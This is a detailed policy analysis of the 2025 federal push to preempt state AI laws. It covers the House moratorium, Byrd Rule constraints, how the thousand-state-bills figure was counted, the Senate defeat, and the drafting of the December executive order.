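The bill exempted state laws whose main purpose is to remove legal obstacles to AI. A clause that Goodwin quotes also exempted requirements under a "generally applicable law" if the state imposed them in the same way on other technology with comparable functions. Obernolte, who had co-led the House task force, told critics to read the bill. He said states could keep enforcing their consumer protection laws against AI companies as long as the laws did not single out AI.

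This exception would have affected Colorado and the frontier bills differently. Colorado could still have used its ordinary discrimination law against an employer whose software rejected applicants because of their race, but it would have lost the impact assessments, the notices and the right to appeal. General law would have replaced less of a frontier bill, since few general laws require a company to plan for a catastrophe in advance, and victims would have had to rely on ordinary liability law afterward. The drafters sorted laws by whether they mentioned AI, which is an easy line to draft and affects a child safety law the same way as SB 1047, so the difference is not evidence that they disliked frontier bills more.

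House Republicans changed the text before the floor vote on 22 May. IAPP reports that the ban now covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI and applied to systems "entered into interstate commerce". The first phrase makes little difference, because limiting and restricting are already forms of regulating. The second tied the ban to Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Democratic state legislators were then arguing that the ban violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

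The exemption for laws with criminal penalties mattered more. It protected laws that make it a crime to distribute sexual deepfakes, although Cantwell pointed out that victims' rights to sue under state law would still have been at risk. It would not have protected SB 1047, which relied on civil penalties, or the Colorado act, which relies on enforcement by the attorney general. DLA Piper noted that the revised text also left unclear whether a state could wait until the ten years ended and then punish a company for what it had done during that time.

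### The committee vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee debated its part of the budget bill on 13 and 14 May, in a session that lasted 26 hours. Members voted separately on four subtitles. They approved the communications subtitle, which contained the moratorium, by 29 to 24, according to the committee's own list of votes, *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Some news reports gave that figure, but The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) reported 30 to 24, which was the vote on the health subtitle.

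The committee voted on the moratorium by itself only once. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, proposed deleting it and lost by 24 votes to 29. Some Democratic critics were open to Congress displacing some state law but disputed how much it should displace and what should replace it. According to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), the California Democrat Scott Peters thought preemption might be appropriate for AI but objected to ten years of it. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reported that Senator Cantwell called the House language "probably too broad" but still wanted Congress to set national standards.

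Guthrie, the committee's chair, also told Privacy Daily that the language had come from Obernolte and members of the House task force. Guthrie published the text, and his is the most direct account of its origin. His account also makes the difference between the task force's report and the bill more striking. In a statement to a hearing a week later, Pallone pointed out that the report had advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it preempted state laws.

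### How the budget rules shaped the ban

With only 53 Senate seats, Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill, where it had to satisfy the Byrd Rule. Any senator can object under the rule, and the presiding officer decides the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure. Setting aside that decision takes 60 votes. The vice president can overrule the parliamentarian, but no vice president has done so in 50 years, according to DLA Piper.

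A ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money, so its link to the budget came from the $500 million for government computers. At the committee session, Obernolte said that the purpose of the provision was to spend this money and that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" for doing so. In his statement to the later hearing, Guthrie argued that if differing state laws held back American developers, federal agencies might find that the tools they needed cost more or did not exist. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, anticipated this argument when the text appeared. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes him as expecting critics to call it "contrived". The link is thin, because a state law on election deepfakes has no obvious effect on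 the Commerce Department's computers.

Obernolte's argument works better for a broad ban than for a narrow one. If the moratorium was there to protect federal purchases of every kind of AI, it had to cover every kind of AI. Republicans would have struggled to present a ban on catastrophic-risk rules alone, or on Colorado's hiring rules alone, as a condition for replacing an old payroll system. The procedure therefore gave them a reason to write a broad text whichever state laws they disliked, so the breadth of the text is poor evidence of which laws they were targeting.

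The budget rules also help explain why the bill contained no federal rules to replace the state ones. In February, according to Obsolete, Obernolte had told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing", but three months later he was defending a bill that did so. A federal safety standard for AI developers would have been regulatory policy, which the Byrd Rule is meant to keep out of budget bills. Cruz announced on 15 May that he also planned to put a ten-year moratorium into a larger AI bill. The missing federal standard therefore doesn't show that backers were content to leave frontier models unregulated for a decade. Obernolte told NOTUS, in *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI*, that he hoped Congress would pass its own law in "months, not years".

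### What the sponsors said

Cruz raised the idea publicly on 8 May, three days before the House text appeared, at a hearing he chaired with Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. In his opening statement he credited a "ten-year internet tax moratorium" from 1998 with keeping state laws from ruining online commerce, although the original ban ran for only three years. He later asked the witnesses whether they would support "a 10-year learning period on states issuing comprehensive AI regulation" or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single federal approach with a "light touch", and the others agreed.

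Cruz named no state law in the remarks that Hendrix reports. His word "comprehensive" suggests he may have meant laws like Colorado's, since Thierer and others used it for laws that cover AI across many parts of the economy. SB 1047 covered only the largest models. But one adjective is weak evidence, and Cruz may have chosen it because it sounded sweeping.

The fullest record of the backers' reasons is *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), the transcript of a subcommittee hearing on 21 May, the day before the floor vote. The committee had scheduled the hearing before it voted on the moratorium, but the moratorium took up much of the discussion. Obernolte explained why Republicans had acted. He called the number of state AI bills in the first five months of the year "very alarming". Legislators had introduced more than a thousand, he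 said, and "this is what is lending urgency to this issue". He then described the $500 million for federal computers and how state laws might interfere with it.

This is the closest any sponsor came to naming a trigger, which was the number of bills. That number can explain why Obernolte acted in 2025, but not why he favoured preemption, because he had already wanted some form of it during the task force's work in 2024. The explanation also suited him politically, since citing a thousand bills offends nobody in particular, while attacking a popular state law could lose votes.

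Obernolte's second reason came from the long fight over data privacy. He said the states had passed their own privacy laws first and now felt "a creative ownership" of them. He blamed the states as the main opponents of a federal privacy standard that would override those laws, and he wanted a moratorium to prevent the same thing from happening with AI. This would be a reason to act before any state AI law became established, whether it dealt with bioweapons, job applications or chatbots.

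Guthrie gave mostly the same reasons. At the committee session he said a patchwork of state laws would be unworkable for an industry whose data centres may draw their power from another state. His statement to the hearing, which a colleague read out, cited the thousand bills and complained that they differed in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. Most of his warnings about bad regulation concerned Europe. He particularly worried about sending an algorithm to an agency like the Food and Drug Administration for approval while China's companies kept releasing products. That fear is closer to the debate over frontier models than to the one over hiring software, but he raised it when talking about Europe, and SB 1047 had not required government approval before release.

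Guthrie said that the governors of Colorado, Connecticut and California had raised concerns about proposed laws in their own states, and that Virginia's governor had vetoed an AI bill. The Virginia bill resembled the Colorado act. In California's case he probably meant the veto of SB 1047, though he did not say so. On 24 June, when a reporter from Broadband Breakfast (*Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium*, 2025) asked about the moratorium, he talked about a national standard and the need to beat China.

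The table shows which state measures each of the three mentioned in these remarks, along with Guthrie's comment about California from March.

| | Frontier bills | Colorado | California | Number of state bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guthrie | Not by name | Cited the governor's concerns | Warned against regulating like "Europe or California" (March); cited the governor's concerns | More than 1,000 |
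| Obernolte | No | Cited the governor's support for a moratorium | No | More than 1,000, "lending urgency" |
| Cruz (8 May) | No | No | No | No |

One Republican, Gabe Evans of Colorado, did build an argument around a single state law. He had voted against the Colorado act as a state legislator. At the hearing he read out three criticisms of it, then said they came from Governor Polis, who had signed it. When he asked Thierer, a witness, why such a law was a problem, Thierer replied that legislators could not agree on the meaning of "developer", "deployer", "consequential decision" or even "artificial intelligence".

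Nobody named SB 1047 or any other frontier bill during the two hours and twenty minutes of the hearing, and nobody discussed mass-casualty risks from AI models. Thierer came closest when he warned of a "Sacramento effect", in which California's rules might govern the whole country, and recalled that Newsom had vetoed "a major AI regulatory effort" after Democrats in Congress urged him to. He was using SB 1047 to show that Democrats, too, thought states could go too far, and backers used Polis's doubts in the same way. SB 1047 may have come up only indirectly because a vetoed bill posed little threat but was still useful as an example of the other party's misgivings.

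The letters that members put into the hearing record include ones from TechNet, retailers' associations in Maryland and Maine, the Nebraska chamber of commerce, and the National Multifamily Housing Council, which represents apartment owners. Shops and landlords could have duties under a law on hiring software or tenant screening, but not under a frontier bill.

Members' public statements may leave out what lobbyists told them in private, and Obsolete judges that SB 1047 "was likely a major inspiration for the preemption push". The article's interviews only partly support this. A consultant to groups opposing the moratorium said it began with technology companies that faced AI bills in several states and wanted to discourage others. A lobbyist called the provision a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, which asked for exactly what it wanted while larger companies held back for fear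 of looking greedy. Both sources were anonymous, and neither traced the provision to SB 1047 in the quoted accounts, though the consultant said Andreessen Horowitz and Meta were the most aggressive opponents of state AI safety rules. If the lobbyist was right about the provision's source, frontier bills could have mattered a good deal to the people who asked for the ban, even if they hardly came up among the members who voted for it.

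### The Senate bargain

On 5 June Senate Republicans published a different version, in which Cruz had made the ten-year moratorium a condition of new money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The bill added $500 million to the programme. A state that accepted any of it would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws or risk its share of the programme's existing $42.5 billion.

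The parliamentarian approved this arrangement on a Saturday in late June, which surprised lobbyists working against the moratorium, but reopened the question the following Thursday. The wording might have let the Commerce Department take existing broadband money from states that accepted none of the new money. After another revision, only states that accepted the new money were at risk.

The new version put the least pressure on the states where frontier bills were furthest along. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which were due to receive similar amounts from the programme, equal to 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. New York could easily have declined the new money and kept the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed that month. California, with its much larger budget, could have done the same. The new version was therefore a poor way to stop frontier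 bills. Cruz probably accepted this weakness because he had no stronger option under the Byrd Rule.

Some Republicans also objected to the measure. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky asked Majority Leader John Thune to remove it, and Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott expressed concerns. Four Republican votes would have been enough to remove it if every Democrat agreed. Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Blackburn. According to an Institute for Law & AI summary quoted by Obsolete, the compromise would shorten the pause from ten years to five and exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the rights to a person's name, likeness, voice and image. But exempt laws would still have to avoid placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The institute expected this condition to cause a great deal of litigation and doubted that the exemptions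 would protect the laws Blackburn had in mind.

The compromise failed, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. At least 52 of the 53 Republicans voted with the Democrats, so some of them must have been willing to support a version of the ban earlier. Once the provision was certain to lose, they had little to gain from voting for it. The vote therefore shows how completely the compromise had failed, but it is much weaker evidence that 99 senators objected to preempting state AI laws.

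### The laws senators wanted to save

The exemptions in the compromise matched Blackburn's concerns, which included child safety. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect people's voices from imitation, including by AI. Cantwell's summary cited laws from her own state, Washington, including those on sexual deepfakes and faked election advertisements. Her examples of general AI laws included the Colorado act, California's transparency rules and Utah's disclosure law, but she listed no frontier bill.

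Other opponents chose similar examples. California House Democrats wrote to the Senate to defend their state's rules on training data and on the use of AI to communicate with patients. Forty state attorneys general warned about explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Hawley complained to The Dispatch that AI might put assistants, accountants and truck drivers out of work. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican in the House, came closest to the concerns behind the frontier bills when she wrote that she would not vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines", but she objected to the ban because it took power away from the states.

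These lists leave out frontier bills because no state had a frontier law in force, and a senator defending state law would naturally point to laws that already protected constituents. Protecting children and musicians also wins more votes than requiring safety protocols for large models. The lists are therefore weak evidence of what the moratorium's drafters wanted to stop. They are better evidence that most members of Congress who fought over the moratorium in the summer of 2025 were not fighting about frontier bills, though such bills may still have motivated the people who lobbied for it.

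The compromise is a little more informative because it shows what the backers were willing to give up. They agreed to exempt child safety laws and likeness rights, at least on paper, but kept the frontier bills and the Colorado act within the ban. None of the Republicans whose votes Cruz needed is known to have asked him to exempt the frontier bills or the Colorado act, so there is no way to tell which he would have exempted first.

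## What the count of a thousand state bills contains

Obernolte and Guthrie both cited a thousand state AI bills to defend the moratorium, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited a similar figure when Trump signed the December order. The number is roughly right for bills that touch on AI in any way. Most of those bills would have put no duties on AI companies, and very few were frontier bills.

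### Where the figure came from

On 9 May, two days before the House text appeared, Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote in *1,000 AI Bills* that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day. They said the "vast majority" were state bills, so the thousand included some from Congress. The Washington Times (2025) likewise reported that the Energy and Commerce Committee had reviewed an analysis of more than 1,000 bills, "largely at the state level". Obernolte, however, described them all as state bills.

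Opponents of the moratorium had much lower counts that same week. On 14 May the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) counted about 550 bills so far that year in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. The Transparency Coalition, which supports AI regulation, counted nearly 600, according to The Markup. Both counts were probably too low. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from a technology trade group that wants preemption, found 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted in NCSL's database, as updated on 10 July. Most legislatures finish their sessions by early summer, so much of the increase probably came from bills that NCSL was slow to catalogue.

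The number of state AI bills was growing quickly by every count. The software trade group BSA found 67 in early February 2023 and 407 a year later, nearly half of them about deepfakes, according to Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024). MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 635 bills in 2024 and 1,136 in 2025 in its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Thierer's figure for 2024 was 743, more than 100 above MultiState's. In June 2026, Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) put the 2026 total above 1,500.

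Other organisations counted only the bills that would matter to companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counted 210, leaving out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal statutes, and bills on subjects such as elections and housing. The Brookings Institution found 260 in the first half of the year, according to PYMNTS's *States Have Introduced 260 AI-Related Bills So Far This Year* (2025). The privacy association IAPP, which tracks only bills that apply to private organisations generally, had 56 by July, according to Winters and Weiland's *Debunking The Deregulators* (2025). That critique, published by the Consumer Federation of America, also cites a much broader database at Vanderbilt University.

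| Count for 2025 | Introduced | Became law | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier and Thierer, to 9 May | 1,000 | not given | AI-related bills, some of them federal |
| NCSL, to 14 May | about 550 | not given | State AI bills |
| CCIA, from NCSL data to July | 1,134 | 131 | Every bill NCSL listed |
| MultiState, to November | 1,136 | 136 | AI "defined broadly" |
| Vanderbilt, to August | 1,065 | 219 | Every AI bill active in 2025 |
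| Brookings, to June | 260 | 22 | AI-related measures |
| Future of Privacy Forum, to October | 210 | 11 signed, 9 awaiting a governor | Bills likely to affect companies |
| IAPP, to July | 56 | 6 | General rules for private organisations |

### What fills the total

MultiState's definition includes bills on study committees, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition. It even covers "right to compute" bills, which limit a state's power to regulate AI. Montana enacted one in April 2025, and Frazier and Thierer praised it in the article that announced the thousand bills. They also approved of bills to study AI or promote its use in government.

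The count includes some bills more than once. New York and several other states often introduce the same measure in both chambers, and MultiState counts each version separately until one becomes law. The RAISE Act was both A6453 in the Assembly and S6953 in the Senate. New York had the most bills in CCIA's table, with 131. Legislators also borrow from one another, and the ACLU (2026) used text analysis to follow model bills from state to state. Ten copies of one bill add ten to the total but conflict with each other less than ten unrelated bills would.

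*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum supplement, gives the best breakdown by subject, sorting 1,033 bills from NCSL's database. The largest groups were health (13.3 percent), government use (12.5 percent) and education (10.6 percent). Only 295 bills would have put obligations on industry, while 685 would not, leaving about 50 unaccounted for. PYMNTS (2025) gave a higher figure, about 450 of roughly 1,000 bills aimed at regulating private parties. The share of bills that would have regulated companies was therefore roughly 30 to 45 percent.

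Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, challenged the number most directly in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025). He judged that about 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers, which would leave about 60 of every thousand. He would be surprised if more than 40 or so in any year mattered for frontier development, and he expected most of those to fail.

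Adler favours regulation more than the moratorium's backers did, but Dean Ball, a critic of state AI laws who had worked on technology policy in Trump's White House, reached a similar conclusion. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that the figure of 1,000 was accurate but that only "several dozen" of the bills were substantively regulatory, which he said was still a lot.

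The laws that passed were milder still. Of the 136 that MultiState had recorded by November, 65 restricted deepfakes, 19 governed public agencies' use of AI, and 26 contained no mandates. The remaining 26 put duties on private developers or deployers, but 21 of those were narrow, covering subjects such as therapy chatbots or health insurers' decisions. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) found that 33 of 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or deployers, and that these came from only 12 states.

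Backers of the moratorium cited the number of state bills as a reason for it, but the count included hundreds that the moratorium probably would not have stopped. In *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, MultiState expected states to remain free to fund AI development, train workers and set rules for their own agencies. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) thought the moratorium was unlikely to apply to California's and New Hampshire's laws on government use of AI, though Cantwell had expected it to apply to Maryland's.

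### The share of frontier and discrimination bills

Three sources suggest that fewer than 20 of the thousand were frontier bills. Frazier and Thierer listed bills resembling California's SB 1047 in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and adding California's SB 53 makes four. Ball, writing later in the summer, knew of only two bills about frontier safety, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Gluck and colleagues put 2.9 percent of their category labels on frontier or foundation models. Their percentages fit a total of 239 labels for 210 bills, since some bills have two, so 2.9 percent is about seven bills. Another 13 or so labels went to "AI safety", a category that includes testing requirements and whistleblower protection. Adding them gives 20, which is certainly too high because SB 53 has both labels.

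The same method works for algorithmic discrimination bills. MultiState counted about a dozen bills that would have put broad duties on businesses using AI. Gluck and colleagues' labels imply about 28 bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions, and another 23 on employment. Not all of these were discrimination bills, so the total of 51 is again a ceiling.

| Share of 1,000 bills | Low | Middle | High |
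|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier bills | 4 (0.4%) | 7 (0.7%) | 20 (2.0%) |
| Algorithmic discrimination bills | 12 (1.2%) | 28 (2.8%) | 51 (5.1%) |

The labels cover bills up to the autumn, so the spring numbers may have been slightly lower. Counting only the 295 bills with industry obligations raises the middle estimates to 2.4 percent for frontier bills and 9.5 percent for discrimination bills. Discrimination bills outnumbered frontier bills on all of these measures. They had also spread to more states, since by Ball's account Colorado's template had reached nearly 20 by early 2025. Five discrimination bills passed at least one chamber during the year, two in California and one each in Connecticut, New York and Virginia, compared with two frontier bills, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

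Advocates of preemption singled out frontier AI more often than discrimination laws, although frontier bills were less common. This rough comparison uses ten documents from May 2024 to May 2025: Thierer's moratorium paper, Polis's signing letter, Kwon's letter on SB 1047, Erwin's article, Andreessen Horowitz's February essay and March submission, OpenAI's and TechNet's submissions, Thierer's April comment, and the article by Frazier and Thierer. In all ten, advocates favored replacing at least some state AI rules with federal policy. Seven documents singled out frontier bills or frontier models, five singled out a discrimination law, and the two from Andreessen Horowitz named neither. Frontier bills were under 1 percent of the total on the middle estimate, and discrimination bills were about 3 percent.

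Ten documents are a small sample, and Thierer wrote or co-wrote three of them. Without those three, the count is four of seven for frontier bills and two of seven for discrimination laws. Several of the others came from AI developers or their trade groups and investors, who had the most to fear from a frontier bill. The 21 May hearing had the opposite pattern, as speakers named Colorado repeatedly and never named a frontier bill.

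A bill can also deserve more attention than its share of the total suggests. OpenAI had good reason to care more about SB 1047 than about a hundred bills creating study committees. The comparison shows which bills the advocates objected to, but not that they were wrong to object.

### What differing state laws cost

The patchwork argument depends on compliance costs. In written testimony for the hearing, Thierer described an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing "hundreds of different regulatory definitions", The Washington Times reported. Even Haykel, who opposed the moratorium as drafted, accepted that preemption could spare startups high compliance costs, but the size of those costs is much less clear.

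CCIA, a trade group, offered the largest estimate. In May 2025, its *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) claimed that preemption would benefit the federal budget by up to $269 billion over ten years. Six months later CCIA raised its estimate to $600 billion, of which $561 billion was extra tax revenue from faster growth. For that part it took the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, a gain of 1.5 percent of GDP by 2035, and credited all of it to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to GDP in 2035 without preemption. For the other $39 billion, CCIA assumed, without citing evidence, that uniform rules would raise AI use among federal contractors by 20 percent. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

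The U.S. Chamber of Commerce based its estimates on an actual law, the Colorado act. A Common Sense Institute study had projected that the act would lead the state to lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030, and Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended the study's method to the whole country. They estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs if such rules slowed small firms' investment in AI, and up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP if productivity also fell by 1 percent. The state and national estimates are hard to reconcile, because the national loss of output is less than eight times Colorado's, while the country has more than fifty times Colorado's population.

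They also don't measure the cost of differing state laws, because they apply Colorado's strict duties everywhere. A federal law with the same duties would cost as much. The Chamber's other evidence is more relevant. It reported that 65 percent of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third would cut back their use of AI under rules like Colorado's and California's. But these answers describe worries and intentions. The Chamber's figure of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California covers privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as those on automated decisions.

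None of these estimates measures the cost of frontier bills. The patchwork argument is also weaker for them, because the states that passed frontier laws passed similar ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares proposals up to June 2026, found that the same four measures recur, while the strictest versions failed. In September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, because the industry is national and the federal government was building expertise in it. It did not think any state was about to set national policy for AI as a whole.

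Definitions of AI varied less than Thierer suggested in his testimony, at least among the bills that advanced. Gluck and colleagues compare the definitions in ten prominent bills. Seven define AI in nearly the same way, as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, although Montana's definition covers only machine learning. New York's two bills follow the definition in a 2020 federal statute, which the moratorium itself used, and Utah's bill has a shorter version of it. A company would still have to check ten texts, and definitions of other terms, such as "consequential decision", may differ more.

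### Whether the number was a cause

The number of bills could itself have caused the push if each new bill added to companies' costs. Most of these bills failed, and a failed bill imposes no compliance costs. But every introduction adds to the costs of reading bills and lobbying against them, which none of the estimates includes. Those costs are real for a company with one lawyer and fifty legislatures to watch. The growth in bills was also a reasonable warning about later years, since passing a tenth of 1,136 bills produces more laws than passing a tenth of 635.

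Alternatively, advocates may have used the total to make a few bills they disliked look like part of a much larger problem. Frazier and Thierer put the figure of a thousand bills in their title but called only two types "particularly problematic", frontier bills and algorithmic discrimination bills. Thierer had already proposed his moratorium when he had counted only about 700 bills. The exemptions also support this explanation. Sponsors alarmed by the number of bills would have had little reason to exempt criminal deepfake laws, since deepfakes were the most common subject of the laws that passed.

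The advocates said openly which bills they objected to, so calling the number a cover goes too far in their case, because it suggests they meant to mislead. The members of Congress who repeated the figure mostly did not mention which bills those were. Given his experience with state privacy laws, Obernolte may well have been sincere, and the total could have been a real reason for him to act quickly, even if Thierer and OpenAI cared mainly about a few of the bills.

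Frontier bills made up very little of the total. Subtracting the highest estimate of 20 from a thousand leaves 980. Subtracting all 51 possible discrimination bills as well leaves 929, which Obernolte could also have called alarming.

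## How the executive order was drafted and what was cut from it

A draft executive order that leaked on 19 November 2025 criticized, in a single paragraph, the "over 1,000 AI bills" in the states, California's frontier law SB 53, and Colorado's AI act. The order Trump signed in December, about three weeks later, mentioned no state law except Colorado's. The draft is the best evidence that the White House was targeting a frontier law, but the signed text seems to be evidence against that. How to weigh the two depends on who changed the text and why.

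### The summer and the September hearing

Andreessen Horowitz supplied a legal theory before anyone had drafted an order. On 2 September, the firm published a case for applying the dormant commerce clause to state AI laws. Under this doctrine, which courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states, states may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has passed no law. The firm had named no state law in February and March, but *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) describes its September argument as being about proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, whose safety benefits the firm doubted.

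On 18 September, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Thierer testified again, and this time he ranked the state rules he wanted Congress to preempt. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) puts rules on frontier laboratories and models first, and compulsory audits and impact assessments for algorithmic bias second. In the spring he had described frontier rules as the easier ones to define. Now he argued that they would harm the rest of the country more than they benefited the state, and that state officials lacked the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge AI safety.

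He wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of frontier models, and was open to federal transparency requirements. He would have let states punish discriminatory harm after the fact under their general laws.

Thierer also said that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation", citing almost 50 AI measures pending in California and more than 130 in New York. California and New York were the two states closest to enacting frontier laws, but his figures covered AI measures of every kind. He quoted Trump's warning, from a July speech, about "lowest common denominator" regulation by a single state. The same phrase appears in the November order.

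Newsom signed SB 53 eleven days after the hearing, and the companies it covers responded politely. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), Anthropic had endorsed the bill, OpenAI was "pleased" that it left a path to harmonization with federal rules, and Meta called it "a positive step". The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) reported that the law immediately became "a top target in Washington". However, the article came out after the draft order had leaked, when it was already known that the White House had singled out SB 53.

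### Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture usually means a company bending regulation to its own advantage, in this case by burdening smaller rivals. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his fears about AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million, which is a good answer to the claim about startups.

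Five weeks after Sacks's post, the draft order blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for "inciting these laws". The wording is so close to the post's that Sacks, or someone who had read it, almost certainly wrote the sentence. The sentence shows that at least one drafter saw state AI laws as the work of the AI safety movement. The claim is poor history, because "these laws" included Colorado's discrimination law, which did not come from that movement.

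Sacks may also have had financial reasons to oppose state AI regulation in general. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, although he had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI. Sacks said the job had cost him a lot of money. The investments explain less well why he chose to fight over frontier safety, since few startups would ever train a model large enough for SB 53 to cover.

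### Political spending

Executives at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI backed Leading the Future, a new $100 million super PAC. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In November, the group named Alex Bores as its first target. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York.

The group's choice of Bores as a target is better evidence of motive than most of what companies said in public, because it cost money and singled out the sponsor of a frontier bill. But he was available as a target because he was on a federal ballot, unlike most sponsors of state AI laws. The group also chose him six months after the House text appeared, so the choice shows what its donors objected to in the autumn, not necessarily in the spring.

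As part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on SB 53. According to The New Republic, the subpoena demanded "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". This contrasts with the company's friendly comment on the signed law.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, put Big Tech's campaign contributions and lobbying at $1.1 billion or more during and since the last election cycle. This larger total is less useful here because the money also bought influence on taxes, antitrust and trade, and nobody can say what share of it concerned state AI laws, let alone frontier laws.

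### The defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so its leaders often attach unrelated measures to it. Unlike the summer's budget bill, it needs Democratic votes in the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported on 20 November that Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise were leading an effort to add a provision preempting some state AI laws to the defense bill. People familiar with the discussions said the effort was meant to "stave off nascent regulation efforts in New York and California".

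This is the clearest report from 2025 of what one of the congressional attempts targeted, and it does not mention Colorado. New York and California were the two states furthest along with frontier laws. But the report described the efforts as ones that would hold companies accountable for harm caused by AI products, and Bloomberg Government later gave chatbots as an example. California had just enacted a law on companion chatbots as well as SB 53. The report therefore supports the claim that the defence-bill attempt targeted frontier laws, but they were probably not its only target.

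Trump endorsed the attempt on 18 November. Duball notes in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that Trump had made no direct public statement supporting the summer moratorium. His November post called for one federal standard that "protects children AND prevents censorship", aims that have little to do with frontier safety.

About 80 House Democrats wrote to congressional leaders on 26 November to oppose both the defence-bill provision and the rumoured order. Opponents of overriding state laws had left frontier laws off their lists in the summer, but this letter described SB 53 as a "common-sense framework". Its signatories included Ro Khanna and Ami Bera of California, who in 2024 had joined a letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. SB 53 was a softer version of that bill, which had won over some former opponents, and its passage into law gave them something to defend in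 Washington.

A deal seems to have been possible. Inside Telecom (2025), retelling a Politico story, reports that several people in the Capitol Hill talks described one involving new federal guardrails on child safety and frontier AI models. They blamed its collapse largely on Sacks. "David was unwilling to make that compromise," one of them said. The account is second-hand, and its anonymous sources had an interest in blaming someone else. If they were right, Sacks objected to more than just having fifty different versions of the same rule, since he also turned down a single federal version offered in exchange for preemption. He may also have rejected the deal because of its child safety terms, or because he expected to win preemption another way with fewer concessions.

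House leaders left preemption out of the final bill in the first week of December, and Scalise said the bill wasn't the "best place" for it. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) cited three sources as saying that the executive order was "back in play".

### Who wrote the order and who was consulted

Sacks is the only person reporters consistently name as having shaped the order. According to Michigan Public, the White House shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, while OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for it for months. Inside Telecom credits him with writing a large part of the text. Transformer, the newsletter that published the full draft, noted that the draft's passage on interstate commerce closely resembled Andreessen Horowitz's September argument. Trump said he had consulted many technology executives and indicated that Apple's Tim Cook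 was one of them.

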